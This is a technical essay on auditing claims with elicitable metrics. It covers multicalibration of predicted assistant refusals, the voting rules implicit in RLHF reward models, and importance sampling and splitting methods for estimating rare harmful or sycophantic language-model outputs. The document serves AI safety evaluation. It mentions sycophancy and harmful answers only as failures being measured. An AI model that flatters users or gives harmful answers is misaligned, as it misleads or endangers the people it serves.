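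To see why, suppose a lender treats the groups differently at the same score. We can divide the range of scores into cells so narrow that two applicants in the sample are unlikely to share one, label each cell A or B at random, and then move every applicant's score slightly, into the nearest cell labeled with that applicant's group. The exact score now determines the group, so knowing the group adds nothing and the lender's claim is true. But to an auditor who doesn't know the labels, the altered data look just like the original. A test that seldom raises a false alarm on the altered data will therefore seldom detect the unequal treatment in the original.

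Sorting scores into bands makes a test possible but changes the claim being tested. If applicants in the 600 to 700 band average 680 in group A and 620 in group B, a lender who ignores group will still approve a larger share of group A, which is Simpson's paradox within a band.

Shah and Peters instead assume that approval and group membership can be predicted reasonably well from the score. The auditor predicts each from the score, multiplies the two prediction errors for every applicant, and averages the products. If the claim is true, the average should be close to zero. Under some technical conditions, the test is valid in large samples if the product of the two mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than 1/n. It can miss a lender who favours group A at low scores and group B at high ones, because the products can cancel.

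The theorem also doesn't apply if the auditor knows the probability of each group at each score. She knows this when an audit assigns names at random, because the chance of getting a given name is then the same for every profile. She can then test whether names affect decisions on otherwise identical applications, however detailed they are.

### Multicalibration

Suppose a model predicts the chance that an assistant will wrongly refuse a request. The predictions are *calibrated* if the assistant wrongly refuses 10% of the requests with a prediction of 10%, and likewise for every other value. *Multicalibration*, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires this within each of many groups, which may overlap. If the predictions are multicalibrated for Swahili and English, the assistant wrongly refuses requests with the same prediction equally often in both languages.

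The idea extends from rates to some other metrics. Noarov and Roth proved in *The Scope of Multicalibration* that, under mild conditions, a metric allows multicalibrated predictions only if it is elicitable. The proof again uses pooling. If two kinds of request have the same true value, a perfect predictor gives them the same prediction. Calibration compares that prediction with the metric's value for the two kinds pooled, which can be different if the metric fails the pooling condition. For example, two kinds of request can each have an expected shortfall of 2 but a pooled value of 2.25, so even the perfect prediction of 2 is not calibrated. The signed gap fails for the same reason. A perfect predictor would report 0 for both deployments in the first example, but their merged sessions have a gap of −24 points.

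For continuous elicitable metrics, Noarov and Roth also give a method for approximate multicalibration. It restricts predictions to a finite grid and finds the group and predicted value where the identification function is furthest from zero, giving more weight to common cases. It then moves those predictions to the best value on the grid and repeats. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 16% of the Swahili requests for which the predicted rate is 10%. Changing these predictions to 16% lowers their average squared error by 0.06² = 0.0036. Each step reduces the total penalty, which can't fall forever, so the procedure stops after a limited number of steps. For expected shortfall, the method also predicts the VaR and calibrates the two together.

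A company that predicts refusals live has to issue each prediction before it sees the outcome, while users and their requests keep changing. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this setting that works for any elicitable metric whose identification function changes smoothly with the predicted value. The algorithm uses a standard learning algorithm to find groups where the predictions are wrong, so it doesn't have to check every group in turn.

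The error measure squares the average miss at each predicted value and adds up the squares over all rounds. With the new algorithm, the total after T rounds grows roughly like T^(1/3). Earlier efficient methods for means and quantiles over similarly general groups gave T^(3/4), while Noarov and Roth's general method achieved T^(1/2) but was inefficient. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the typical miss over a million predictions would be about 1 percentage point with the new algorithm, compared with 3 for T^(1/2) and 18 for T^(3/4).

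## 2023 onward: aggregates of human preferences

Forecasting how often an assistant wrongly refuses requires a way to tell which refusals are wrong. But people disagree about much of what an assistant does, such as how bluntly it answers a medical question, so there is no agreed label. Developers therefore show people two replies to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the assistant on their choices.

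*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A *reward model* gives each reply a score r. The *Bradley–Terry model* uses these scores to predict that a random rater prefers reply A to reply B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The developer fits the scores to the raters' choices with the log penalty, then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring replies without drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

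The scores amount to a claim about what people prefer. Whether data can check that claim depends on how we define a group's preference when its members disagree, and voting theory offers several definitions.

### Elections as metrics

Here the outcome Y is one rater's ballot, a ranking of the possible replies. The outcome distribution gives the share of raters with each ranking, and a voting rule is a functional that turns these shares into a winner, or several tied winners. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

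| | First places | Borda points | Head-to-head votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 7 | beats green 5–0, loses to blue 2–3 |
| Blue | 3 | 6 | beats red 3–2, beats green 3–2 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | loses to both |

The *plurality* winner is the option with the most first-place votes, which here is blue. The *Borda* rule gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot, and red wins 7 to 6. A *Condorcet winner* beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, and here blue is the Condorcet winner.

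In 1975 Peyton Young studied an axiom called *reinforcement*, which says that if two electorates each choose the same option, they must also choose it when their ballots are counted together. This is Osband's pooling condition applied to elections. Voting theorists also call reinforcement "consistency", but it is unrelated to consistent estimators or consistent scoring functions. Plurality and Borda satisfy it because both add up points ballot by ballot. Both are *scoring rules*, which give a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) recounts Young's proof that scoring rules are the only rules that satisfy reinforcement, among those that treat all options alike and meet a continuity condition.

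Every scoring rule has a penalty that ranks reported winners correctly. For plurality, the penalty is 0 if the ballot ranks the reported option first and 1 otherwise. For Borda, it is the number of options the ballot ranks above the reported one. In the five-person example, the Borda penalties add up to 3 for red, 4 for blue and 8 for green, so red is the best report.

Adding up penalties also resembles adding up log-likelihoods. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2012) assumes that there is a correct winner and that each ballot is an independent, noisy estimate of it. Every scoring rule then picks the most likely winner under some model of the noise, but no rule that violates reinforcement does so under any model. This supports using scoring rules if raters disagree by mistake, but only weakly if they disagree because they want different things.

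### Why the Condorcet winner has no score

If two electorates have the same Condorcet winner, that candidate wins every head-to-head vote in each, so it also wins every head-to-head vote when the electorates are pooled. The Condorcet winner passes the pooling condition whenever it exists, but passing does not guarantee that it has a score.

For a choice among finitely many options, the exact condition is geometric. Treat each outcome distribution as a point t whose coordinates are the shares of the different ballots. Each option then has a region of points where it wins. The regions form a *power diagram* if every option i can have a site p_i and a weight w_i such that i wins exactly where

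|t − p_i|² − w_i

is smallest. With equal weights, each point belongs to its nearest site. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (2017) gives the most likely weather as an example, with sites at the points where sun, rain or snow is certain.

Nicolas Lambert and Yoav Shoham showed in 2009 that a finite choice is elicitable exactly when its regions form a power diagram. Frongillo and Kash (2012) extended the theorem and gave a short proof in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*. A power diagram assigns the ballot shares t to the option i with the smallest |t − p_i|² − w_i, which expands to |t|² − 2p_i·t + |p_i|² − w_i. The term |t|² is the same for every option, so it can't affect which is smallest, and the rest is linear in t plus a constant. An expected penalty has the same form because it is an average over ballots, so every power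 diagram corresponds to a penalty and vice versa.

Three Condorcet regions can't fit together in this way. Write m(R,G) for the share of ballots that rank red above green minus the share that rank green above red, and define m(G,B) and m(B,R) similarly. Suppose some penalty were strictly consistent for the Condorcet winner. Let d(R,G) be the expected penalty for reporting green minus that for reporting red, and define d(G,B) and d(B,R) in the same way. Each option's expected penalty then appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so

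d(R,G) + d(G,B) + d(B,R) = 0.

Now consider electorates in which red and green both beat blue. Red is the Condorcet winner if m(R,G) is positive and green is if it is negative, so d(R,G) must change sign exactly where m(R,G) does. Both are linear in the ballot shares, which means that d(R,G) = a·m(R,G) for some positive number a. The same reasoning gives positive numbers b and c for the other two pairs, and therefore

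a·m(R,G) + b·m(G,B) + c·m(B,R) = 0

for every electorate. If everyone ranks red, green, blue, the three margins are 1, 1 and −1, so a + b = c. If everyone ranks green, blue, red, they are −1, 1 and 1, so b + c = a. Together these equations give b = 0, which contradicts b being positive. The margins are linearly independent, so no positive multiples of them can always cancel.

The proof uses only electorates that have a Condorcet winner, so its result about the score holds however a winner is chosen in the others. Some electorates have no Condorcet winner because majorities can prefer red to blue, blue to green and green to red. Choosing a winner in those cases also breaks reinforcement. Suppose six more people join the five. Two rank red, blue, green, two rank blue, green, red, and two rank green, red, blue. The colours are interchangeable among these six, so a rule that treats options alike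 must declare a three-way tie. Blue is then a winner in both groups, and reinforcement requires it to win among all eleven people, but the Condorcet winner is red, which beats blue 6–5 and green 7–4.

An auditor can still check majorities one pair at a time. If a developer reports that most people prefer blue to red, the auditor can assign a penalty of 1 for each ballot that disagrees, so reporting the true majority preference gives the lower expected penalty. Three such reports, one for each pair, identify the Condorcet winner if there is one. The developer could also report a whole ranking, with a penalty of 1 for each pair on which a ballot disagrees with it. The ranking with the lowest total penalty, called the Kemeny ranking, puts the Condorcet winner first whenever one exists, because moving that option up past the others reduces the total. As with the variance, the auditor can score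 a report that includes the metric along with other information, even though the metric can't be scored on its own.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell examined what the standard log penalty does when raters differ in ways not captured in the reward model's inputs. These differences, which they call *hidden context*, include the rater's identity, mood and understanding of the instructions. They proved that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, and a separate score for each option, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count.

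Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of the same result. Where the expected penalty is at its minimum, its slope with respect to each score is zero, which means that each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. Raising an option's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent, so whichever of two options has the higher average win rate must also have the higher score. The average win rate is the Borda count on a different scale, so the scores rank the options by Borda count.

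In the five-person example, the average win rates against the other two colours are 70% for red, 60% for blue and 20% for green. With green's score set to 0, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for red and 1.24 for blue. These imply that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. For a single pair, the log penalty is lowest at the true rate, but here two score differences must determine three rates, and no scores fit all three. An auditor can show that the 58% is wrong using only comparisons between red and blue.

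Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the example on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with 2,048 simulated comparisons. Standard training made it answer red almost every time. When they removed green from the options, it answered blue. The experiment has one prompt and three one-word answers, so it confirms the theorem but doesn't measure how often such reversals happen with real raters.

The winner also depends on which replies the developer compares. Suppose green makes up a share g of the replies drawn for comparison. If a colour compared with itself counts as a tie, red's average win rate minus blue's is 0.4g − 0.1(1 − g), so red wins only if green makes up more than a fifth of the draws. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models often produce many near-copies of one answer, and that these copies can change the rewards of other answers even when nobody's preferences change. A claim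 about the Borda winner is therefore incomplete unless the developer states how it drew the replies.

Another choice that looks technical is whether to keep raters' disagreement in the data. Many developers replace the votes on each pair with a single majority label before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule from Borda to *Copeland*, which ranks options by how many other options they beat in head-to-head majority votes. Under Copeland, blue wins in the example.

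Defenders of Borda like that it favours a reply most people find acceptable over one that a narrow majority loves, while critics say it rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it also gives raters a reason to lie. If the three people who prefer blue falsely ranked red last, red would drop to 4 points and blue would win with 6.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for effects of hidden context in HH-RLHF, a public data set in which raters judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained reward models on it and counted how often, on prompts designed to trick an assistant, each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one.

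| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard method | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, range of scores, cautious ranking | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use a model that predicts a range of possible scores for each reply. The cautious version ranks replies by the low end of that range, which penalises replies that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. The improvement came from this ranking rule, since predicting a range did not help by itself. The width of the range depends on the model's assumptions, because different spreads of opinion can produce the same win rates.

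### What comparisons leave out

Rankings contain more information than pairwise comparisons. Suppose one rater ranks three options green, red, blue and a second ranks them blue, red, green. Every pair is tied 1–1, and red has no first places. If the two instead rank them red, green, blue and blue, green, red, every pair is again tied, but red has half the first places. Pairwise data therefore can't identify an option's share of first places, which can be counted directly from the rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Borda and its rescaled versions are the only scoring rules whose results can always be computed from pairwise shares.

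Even complete rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one reply to another. Many developers would like an assistant to maximise *average utility*, the average benefit to its users. Suppose 60% of users prefer reply A to reply B and 40% prefer B to A. If the 60% gain 1 from A and the 40% gain 3 from B, then B is better by 0.6 on average. If the 60% gain 3 and the 40% gain 1, A is better by 1.4. Users make the same choices in both cases, so even unlimited data of this kind, with no bias or scoring problems, can't identify average utility or show which reply is better.

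Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on paying for college in the United States. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing this information and 20% gain 10, including it raises average utility by 1.2, but training on comparisons makes the chatbot leave it out. Another voting rule wouldn't help, because with two options Borda, Copeland and plurality all follow the majority.

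The Borda ranking can also differ from the ranking by average utility when the option with the higher average wins every pairwise majority vote. In another of their examples, option a has utility 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, b has utility 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and c has utility 2 for everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and the majority votes give the same order. But b beats c with 90% of the vote, while a beats each of the others with only 60%, so the reward model ranks b first.

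### How much average utility is lost

Voting theorists measure this loss by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method achieves. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) reports that, without further assumptions, no deterministic rule has bounded distortion, and with many voters the best randomised rule picks an option uniformly at random.

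Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, found much better bounds by assuming that people's choices are noisy in an informative way. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), so close calls are more random than clear ones. The number β says how decisive users are. If each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

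(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

When β = 5, a user picks a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0 with probability 99.3%, and the bound is about 2.5.

The following example comes close to this bound. Suppose 10% of users value one reply at 1 and the other 90% value it at 0. There are many other replies, each of which the 10% value at 0 and the 90% value at 0.044. The first reply's average value is 0.1, about two and a half times the average of roughly 0.04 for each of the others. When users compare it with any other reply, the 10% nearly always choose it and the 90% choose it about 44.5% of the time, so it wins 50% of comparisons overall. The other replies also tie with one another. Because every win rate is 50%, no method can identify the best reply from these comparisons.

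The bias arises because σ flattens for strong preferences. If the probability of a choice were linear in utility, counting choices would measure average utility without bias. When β is small, σ is almost linear over the relevant range and the bound approaches 1. More accurate raters, who have a larger β, can therefore make average utility harder to recover.

Gölz and colleagues proved that *maximal lotteries*, a randomised voting rule, attain the lower bound. Borda's distortion is at least about β for large β and at most proportional to β². When training must also keep the assistant close to its original behaviour, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β, and it can be unlimited if the developer picks the two replies in a pair together instead of independently. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method based on maximal lotteries, keeps the same bound in both settings. For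 developers who want a definite winner, *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) finds that Copeland is close to the best choice.

Distortion can also have causes other than disagreement between people. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) treats user requests as the voters and a model's problem-solving strategies as the candidates. A model that can't tell two requests apart has to use the same strategy for both, even if one strategy is slightly better for the first request and another is far better for the second. With m strategies, the worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to √m, even with unlimited comparisons and raters who make no mistakes.

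### Assumptions and data that help

Siththaranjan and colleagues give one condition under which the standard method ranks options by average utility. Each rater's deviation from the average must be random, independent across options, and have the same spread for every option. This is plausible if raters differ only because of carelessness. The condition fails in the Pell Grant example, where raters' opinions vary far more about the grant information than about ordinary advice.

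Repeated comparisons by the same person are another remedy. Gölz and colleagues note that with many noisy choices from one user, the Bradley–Terry model recovers her utilities up to a constant, and the developer can then average across users. This requires β to be the same for everyone. If one user chooses more consistently than another only because she is more decisive, the method will overestimate the relative strength of her preferences. Zhao and colleagues object that such noise models are mostly unverifiable. They add that under a different model, in which win probabilities are proportional to the utilities themselves, the distortion still grows in proportion to m.

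Knowing which kind of user made each comparison also helps. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that full feedback from every type of user lets a developer learn the policy with the highest average reward. They also prove that no loss function that trains the assistant directly, without a reward model, can do this both consistently and with a reasonable amount of data.

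The simplest addition is to ask raters how much better one reply is than another. If every rater scored replies on a shared scale, average utility would be an ordinary mean, with an unbiased estimator and a scoring function. Zhao and colleagues cite a result that a number of such ratings proportional to log² m is enough to keep the distortion below a constant. The remaining difficulty is getting raters to share a scale, because one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 9.

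### Maximal lotteries and axioms

Some researchers doubt that anyone can measure utility and propose choosing a voting rule for its properties instead. Maura-Rivero and colleagues favour maximal lotteries. A lottery gives each option a probability. It is maximal if an option drawn from it does at least as well, on average, as any rival option in head-to-head votes. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets probability 1. If three options beat one another in a circle by equal margins, each gets probability one third. In the Gemma experiment, a model trained with a method based on maximal lotteries chose blue in the five-person example, whether or not green was an option. With circular preferences, it chose each colour about a third of the time, whereas a model with standard training settled on one colour arbitrarily.

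They favour the rule because it needs only pairwise comparisons, isn't distorted by near-copies of an option, and satisfies reinforcement. They also cite a proof that it is the only randomised rule that meets a version of the conditions Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 to be incompatible for ordinary voting. But the rule ignores how strongly people hold their preferences, so in the Pell Grant example it too would follow the high-income majority every time.

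A maximal lottery has no scoring function based on single ballots, because such a function would also work for the Condorcet winner, which has none. An auditor can still refute a false claim that a lottery is maximal. For each rival option, she computes on each ballot the probability that an option drawn from the lottery ranks above the rival, minus the probability that it ranks below. The lottery is maximal exactly when the average over all ballots is at least zero for every rival. In the five-person example, the lottery that always picks red averages −0.2 against blue, so it is not maximal. Because each average is an ordinary mean, she can test it with a fixed sample or by betting.

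Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, also argue for axioms when disagreement reflects values rather than mistakes, but they start from how reward models generalise. A reward model can't learn a separate score for every possible reply, so it computes scores from features of the reply. Ge and colleagues represent each score as a weighted sum of these features. They proved that, under this restriction, fitting the weights with the Bradley–Terry penalty or any of a broad class of convex penalties can rank reply b above reply a even when every rater prefers a. It can also miss a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even if some choice of weights would produce it.

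Every rule that uses only majority results can also override a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule that respects every unanimous preference and fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each place the option with the most head-to-head wins among those the weighted sums allow. This rule satisfies both axioms, but it lacks the convex penalty that makes ordinary reward models easy to train.

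## 2024–2026: estimating the probability of rare language-model outputs

Once someone has decided which answers count as harmful, the probability that a model gives a harmful answer is a failure rate, so it has an unbiased estimator, a scoring function and an identification function. When that probability is tiny, it is hard to estimate precisely because estimates from any sample of practical size vary widely around the true value.

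### What plain sampling costs

If an auditor runs n independent trials, each with failure probability p, she sees no failures with probability (1−p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, she can be 95% confident that the failure probability is at most about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million answers, she needs about three million answers without a failure.

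Estimating the probability of a rare failure by counting failures takes many trials. If the true probability is p, the failure rate observed over n trials has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), which is close to √(p/n) when p is small. Dividing by p gives a relative error of 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. At one failure in a million, that means 100 million trials. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) applies the same formula to a model that is right 99.999% of the time and gets 10 million trials.

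### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for the alteration. Write p(x) for the probability that the model gives answer x, q(x) for the probability that an altered version gives it, and h(x) for 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is

Σ p(x)·h(x) = Σ q(x)·[p(x)/q(x)]·h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over draws from the altered version, where each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The sample average of these weighted counts is therefore an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure probability, as long as q gives every possible failure a nonzero probability.

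Suppose a model fails once in a million answers and an altered version fails in a tenth of them, with every failing answer 100,000 times as likely as before. Each failure from the altered version is then given a weight of 0.00001. A sample of 1,000 answers from that version contains about 100 failures, so the estimate of the original model's failure rate is about 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million. The estimate has a relative error of about 9.5%, and sampling the original model directly would take 111 million answers to match that.

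The ideal altered version would produce only failures, with the same relative frequencies as the original model's failures. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so one sample would be enough to determine it. But building this version requires already knowing the failure probability, so practical methods use an approximation of it.

Kim and colleagues change the choice of questions rather than the model. They turned school maths problems into templates with about 100,000 variants each, then used an algorithm to learn which variants a model tends to get wrong. On one template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b came from variants in which a certain fraction was 2/7. Because failures were concentrated in this way, importance sampling matched the precision of uniform sampling with up to 156 times fewer model calls. The reduction is smaller when failures are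 more scattered. For one smaller model, it was about 4-fold with a majority vote over 4 attempts and 16-fold with 16 attempts, since voting removes random errors and leaves systematic ones. The method also distinguished two models that both scored above 99.9% on the same template, with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. It needs no access to a model's internals, because the auditor chooses the questions and knows their probabilities.

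### A benchmark with known probabilities

Research on this problem in language models started with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on rare outputs whose true probabilities they could find by brute force. They used three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish or Python tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each kind and selected 256 tokens that it predicted as the next token for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities with computation equivalent to 65,536 model calls. Plain sampling with that many calls would usually miss the token.

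Two of the four methods are importance samplers, which sample more often from inputs likely to produce the chosen token. One adjusts each input position separately, and the other changes an input step by step, so it can find combinations of tokens that together make the chosen token more likely.

The remaining two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations, the numbers from which it computes its output. *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. For example, suppose an output requires two conditions, each of which holds for one input in 10,000. The sample would contain each condition six or seven times but probably never both together. Multiplying their frequencies gives one in 100 million, which is correct if the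 conditions are independent but too low if they tend to occur together. The other method, which is the simplest, fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score.

Both importance samplers did better than QLD, which did better than the bell-curve method. The bell-curve method barely improved on giving every token the same estimate. The importance sampler that treats positions separately did better on the smaller models, and the other did better on the larger ones.

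Wu and Hilton still doubt that importance sampling is enough, because it has to find failures to estimate their probability. They imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash. An importance sampler would therefore estimate the probability of any particular hash as zero. Someone who treated the hash as random would get the probability right without finding such an input.

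### Harmful answers to repeated queries

Real failures usually involve whole answers rather than single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* studies such failures by repeating queries. The table shows the share of the 313 queries to which each model gave at least one harmful answer. A greedy answer uses the most likely token at every step.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
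|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A query with a failure probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing in the last column, so the figure there can be high even when the risk per answer is very low. The figure also depends on the accuracy of the automated judge that labelled the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of queries that produced only safe answers would appear in that column.

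The team then estimated each query's failure probability using importance sampling, which means sampling from an altered version of the model and reweighting the answers. Estimates from 500 to 1,000 samples per query generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Importance sampling also did at least as well as plain sampling for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (invented facts), and its advantage was greater when the behaviour was rarer.

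The comparison left out every query for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer, which excluded the queries with the rarest failures. At a probability of one in 10,000, the plain estimate also rests on about one failure. The experiment therefore supports the method for probabilities down to roughly one in 10,000, but some of the reported estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion for a query to Phi-4.

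An accurate estimate for one wording can also be a poor measure of the risk from users, who phrase things differently. The team had another model reword each query 25 times without changing its meaning. For the same Phi-4 query, the highest estimate among the rewordings was 1.5 in 1,000, so the average over all 26 wordings is at least 58 in a million. That is more than ten million times the estimate for the original.

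This form of importance sampling requires the model's weights to build the altered version and to calculate how probable each sampled answer is under both versions. An outside auditor who can only send prompts and read answers has to use a different method.

### How an unbiased estimate can mislead

A method of estimation can be right on average even if almost every estimate it produces is badly wrong. Suppose a model fails once in a million answers and an auditor samples 1,000. In 99.9% of audits she sees no failure and reports zero. In nearly all the others she sees one and reports one in 1,000, which is a thousand times too high. Over many audits, her estimates still average out to the true rate of one in a million.

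An auditor who sees no failures at least knows she has learned little, but importance sampling can produce a wrong estimate that looks precise. Suppose the same model has two kinds of failure.

| | Probability, original model | Probability, altered version | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common kind | 9 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.09 |
| Rare kind | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 | 0.000001 |

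The altered version mostly produces the rare kind. In 99% of samples of 1,000 answers, the common kind does not appear. The auditor then gets an estimate of about one in 10 million with an apparent relative error of 9.5%, although the true value is ten times higher. In the remaining 1% of samples, a single failure of the common kind raises the estimate to about 90 in a million, 90 times too high. These errors cancel on average, but an auditor who runs the test only once cannot tell that the estimate is wrong.

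A common precaution is to draw some of the sample from the original distribution, p. If a tenth of the draws come from p, q(x) is at least a tenth of p(x), so no weight can exceed 10. Kim and colleagues do this, and the Phi-4 study also considered mixtures with the original model. Mixing prevents the most extreme estimates but does not ensure that a sample contains the important failures. In the example, all the weights were already far below 10.

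Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran Wu and Hilton's benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that both importance samplers frequently returned zero for the rarest tokens.

### Multilevel splitting

Another method, *multilevel splitting*, approaches rare failures in steps. It requires a severity score rather than a pass or fail. The auditor runs an initial sample, keeps the most severe tenth, and uses those cases to generate new ones that are at least as severe. She then keeps the most severe tenth of the new cases and repeats the process until she reaches the failures she cares about. The estimated probability is the product of the shares she kept, so six steps that each keep a tenth give an estimate of one in a million.

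With 1,000 cases per step, each share has a relative error of about 9.5%. If all the cases were independent, the product of six shares would use 6,000 trials and have a relative error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need more than 18 million trials to reach the same error. Real errors are larger because new cases resemble the ones they started from.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting without access to the models' internals in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They tested ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They counted an answer as a failure if it ran to at least 20,000 tokens or, for the open-weight models only, if it consisted almost entirely of repetition. Such answers waste computing power, but their content is not harmful.

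For example, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, a tenth of the answers in the first round exceeded 878 tokens, a tenth in the second exceeded 1,719, and a tenth in the third exceeded 8,118. In the last round, about a third reached 20,000. The estimated probability of an answer reaching 20,000 tokens is the product of these shares, 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 0.034%. The procedure used 3,700 answers, and a plain sample of that size would contain only one or two that long on average. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%.

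Eshra and colleagues compared splitting with plain sampling in four settings, and in each, the average of five splitting runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They limit their claims about accuracy to the range of probabilities in these comparisons.

The estimates also can't be read as failure rates in ordinary use, because the prompts came from a fixed recipe that turns random numbers into strings of 40 tokens from a reference model's vocabulary. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude. Changing the reference model changes the prompts, and therefore the probability being estimated. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, 54.5% of answers were overlong when the prompts came from its own vocabulary, compared with 0.9% when they came from a small Qwen model's vocabulary. An auditor can still use one fixed recipe to compare models.

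Splitting can also happen while the model is still writing an answer. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the model at intervals and group the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. Suppose 990 out of 1,000 partial answers look harmless and 10 look risky. The auditor might generate 500 continuations from each group. The 500 risky continuations share the weight of the original 10, so each has a weight of 0.00002 instead of 0.001. If 5 of them end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated probability of failure is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000.

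Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is unbiased however the auditor forms the groups. A poor grouping only increases the variance, though the auditor may then see mostly zeros again. Their grouping uses the model's internal activations, so it requires access to those activations but not building an altered model. If the auditor later changes her definition of failure, she can rescore the same answers and still get an unbiased estimate. An importance sampler designed for the old definition, by contrast, may hardly ever produce the new kind of failure.

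### Choosing a penalty for tiny probabilities

Squared error is a poor measure for comparing these methods on tiny probabilities, because a method that always answered 0 would score very well. If the true value is one in a million, an estimate of 0 has a squared error of 10⁻¹², while an estimate of one in 100,000 has 81 times as much.

Wu and Hilton used the *Itakura–Saito loss* instead. For a true probability p and an estimate x it is

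p/x − ln(p/x) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so an estimate ten times too high gives the same loss however rare the output is. But an estimate of 0 makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Nobody could make that adjustment in real use, when the true probabilities are unknown.

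Parulekar and Liu propose a family of penalties that handles zeros directly:

∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = x.

The integral adds up the distance from the truth at every value between p and x, giving more weight to values near zero when α is larger. This corresponds to choosing h(t) = (t + ε)^(−α) in Osband's principle. Setting α = 0 gives half the squared error, and α = 2 with ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low receive practically the same penalty, and above 1.5 the underestimate receives the larger one. The small constant ε keeps the penalty for an estimate of 0 finite. Parulekar and Liu also multiply each penalty by p^(α−2), so that rare and less rare outputs contribute about equally to the average.

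The following table gives the penalties when the true probability is one in a million. The last column uses Parulekar and Liu's choice of ε, 3.5 × 10⁻¹².

| Estimate | Squared error (× 10¹²) | Itakura–Saito | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 1,065 |
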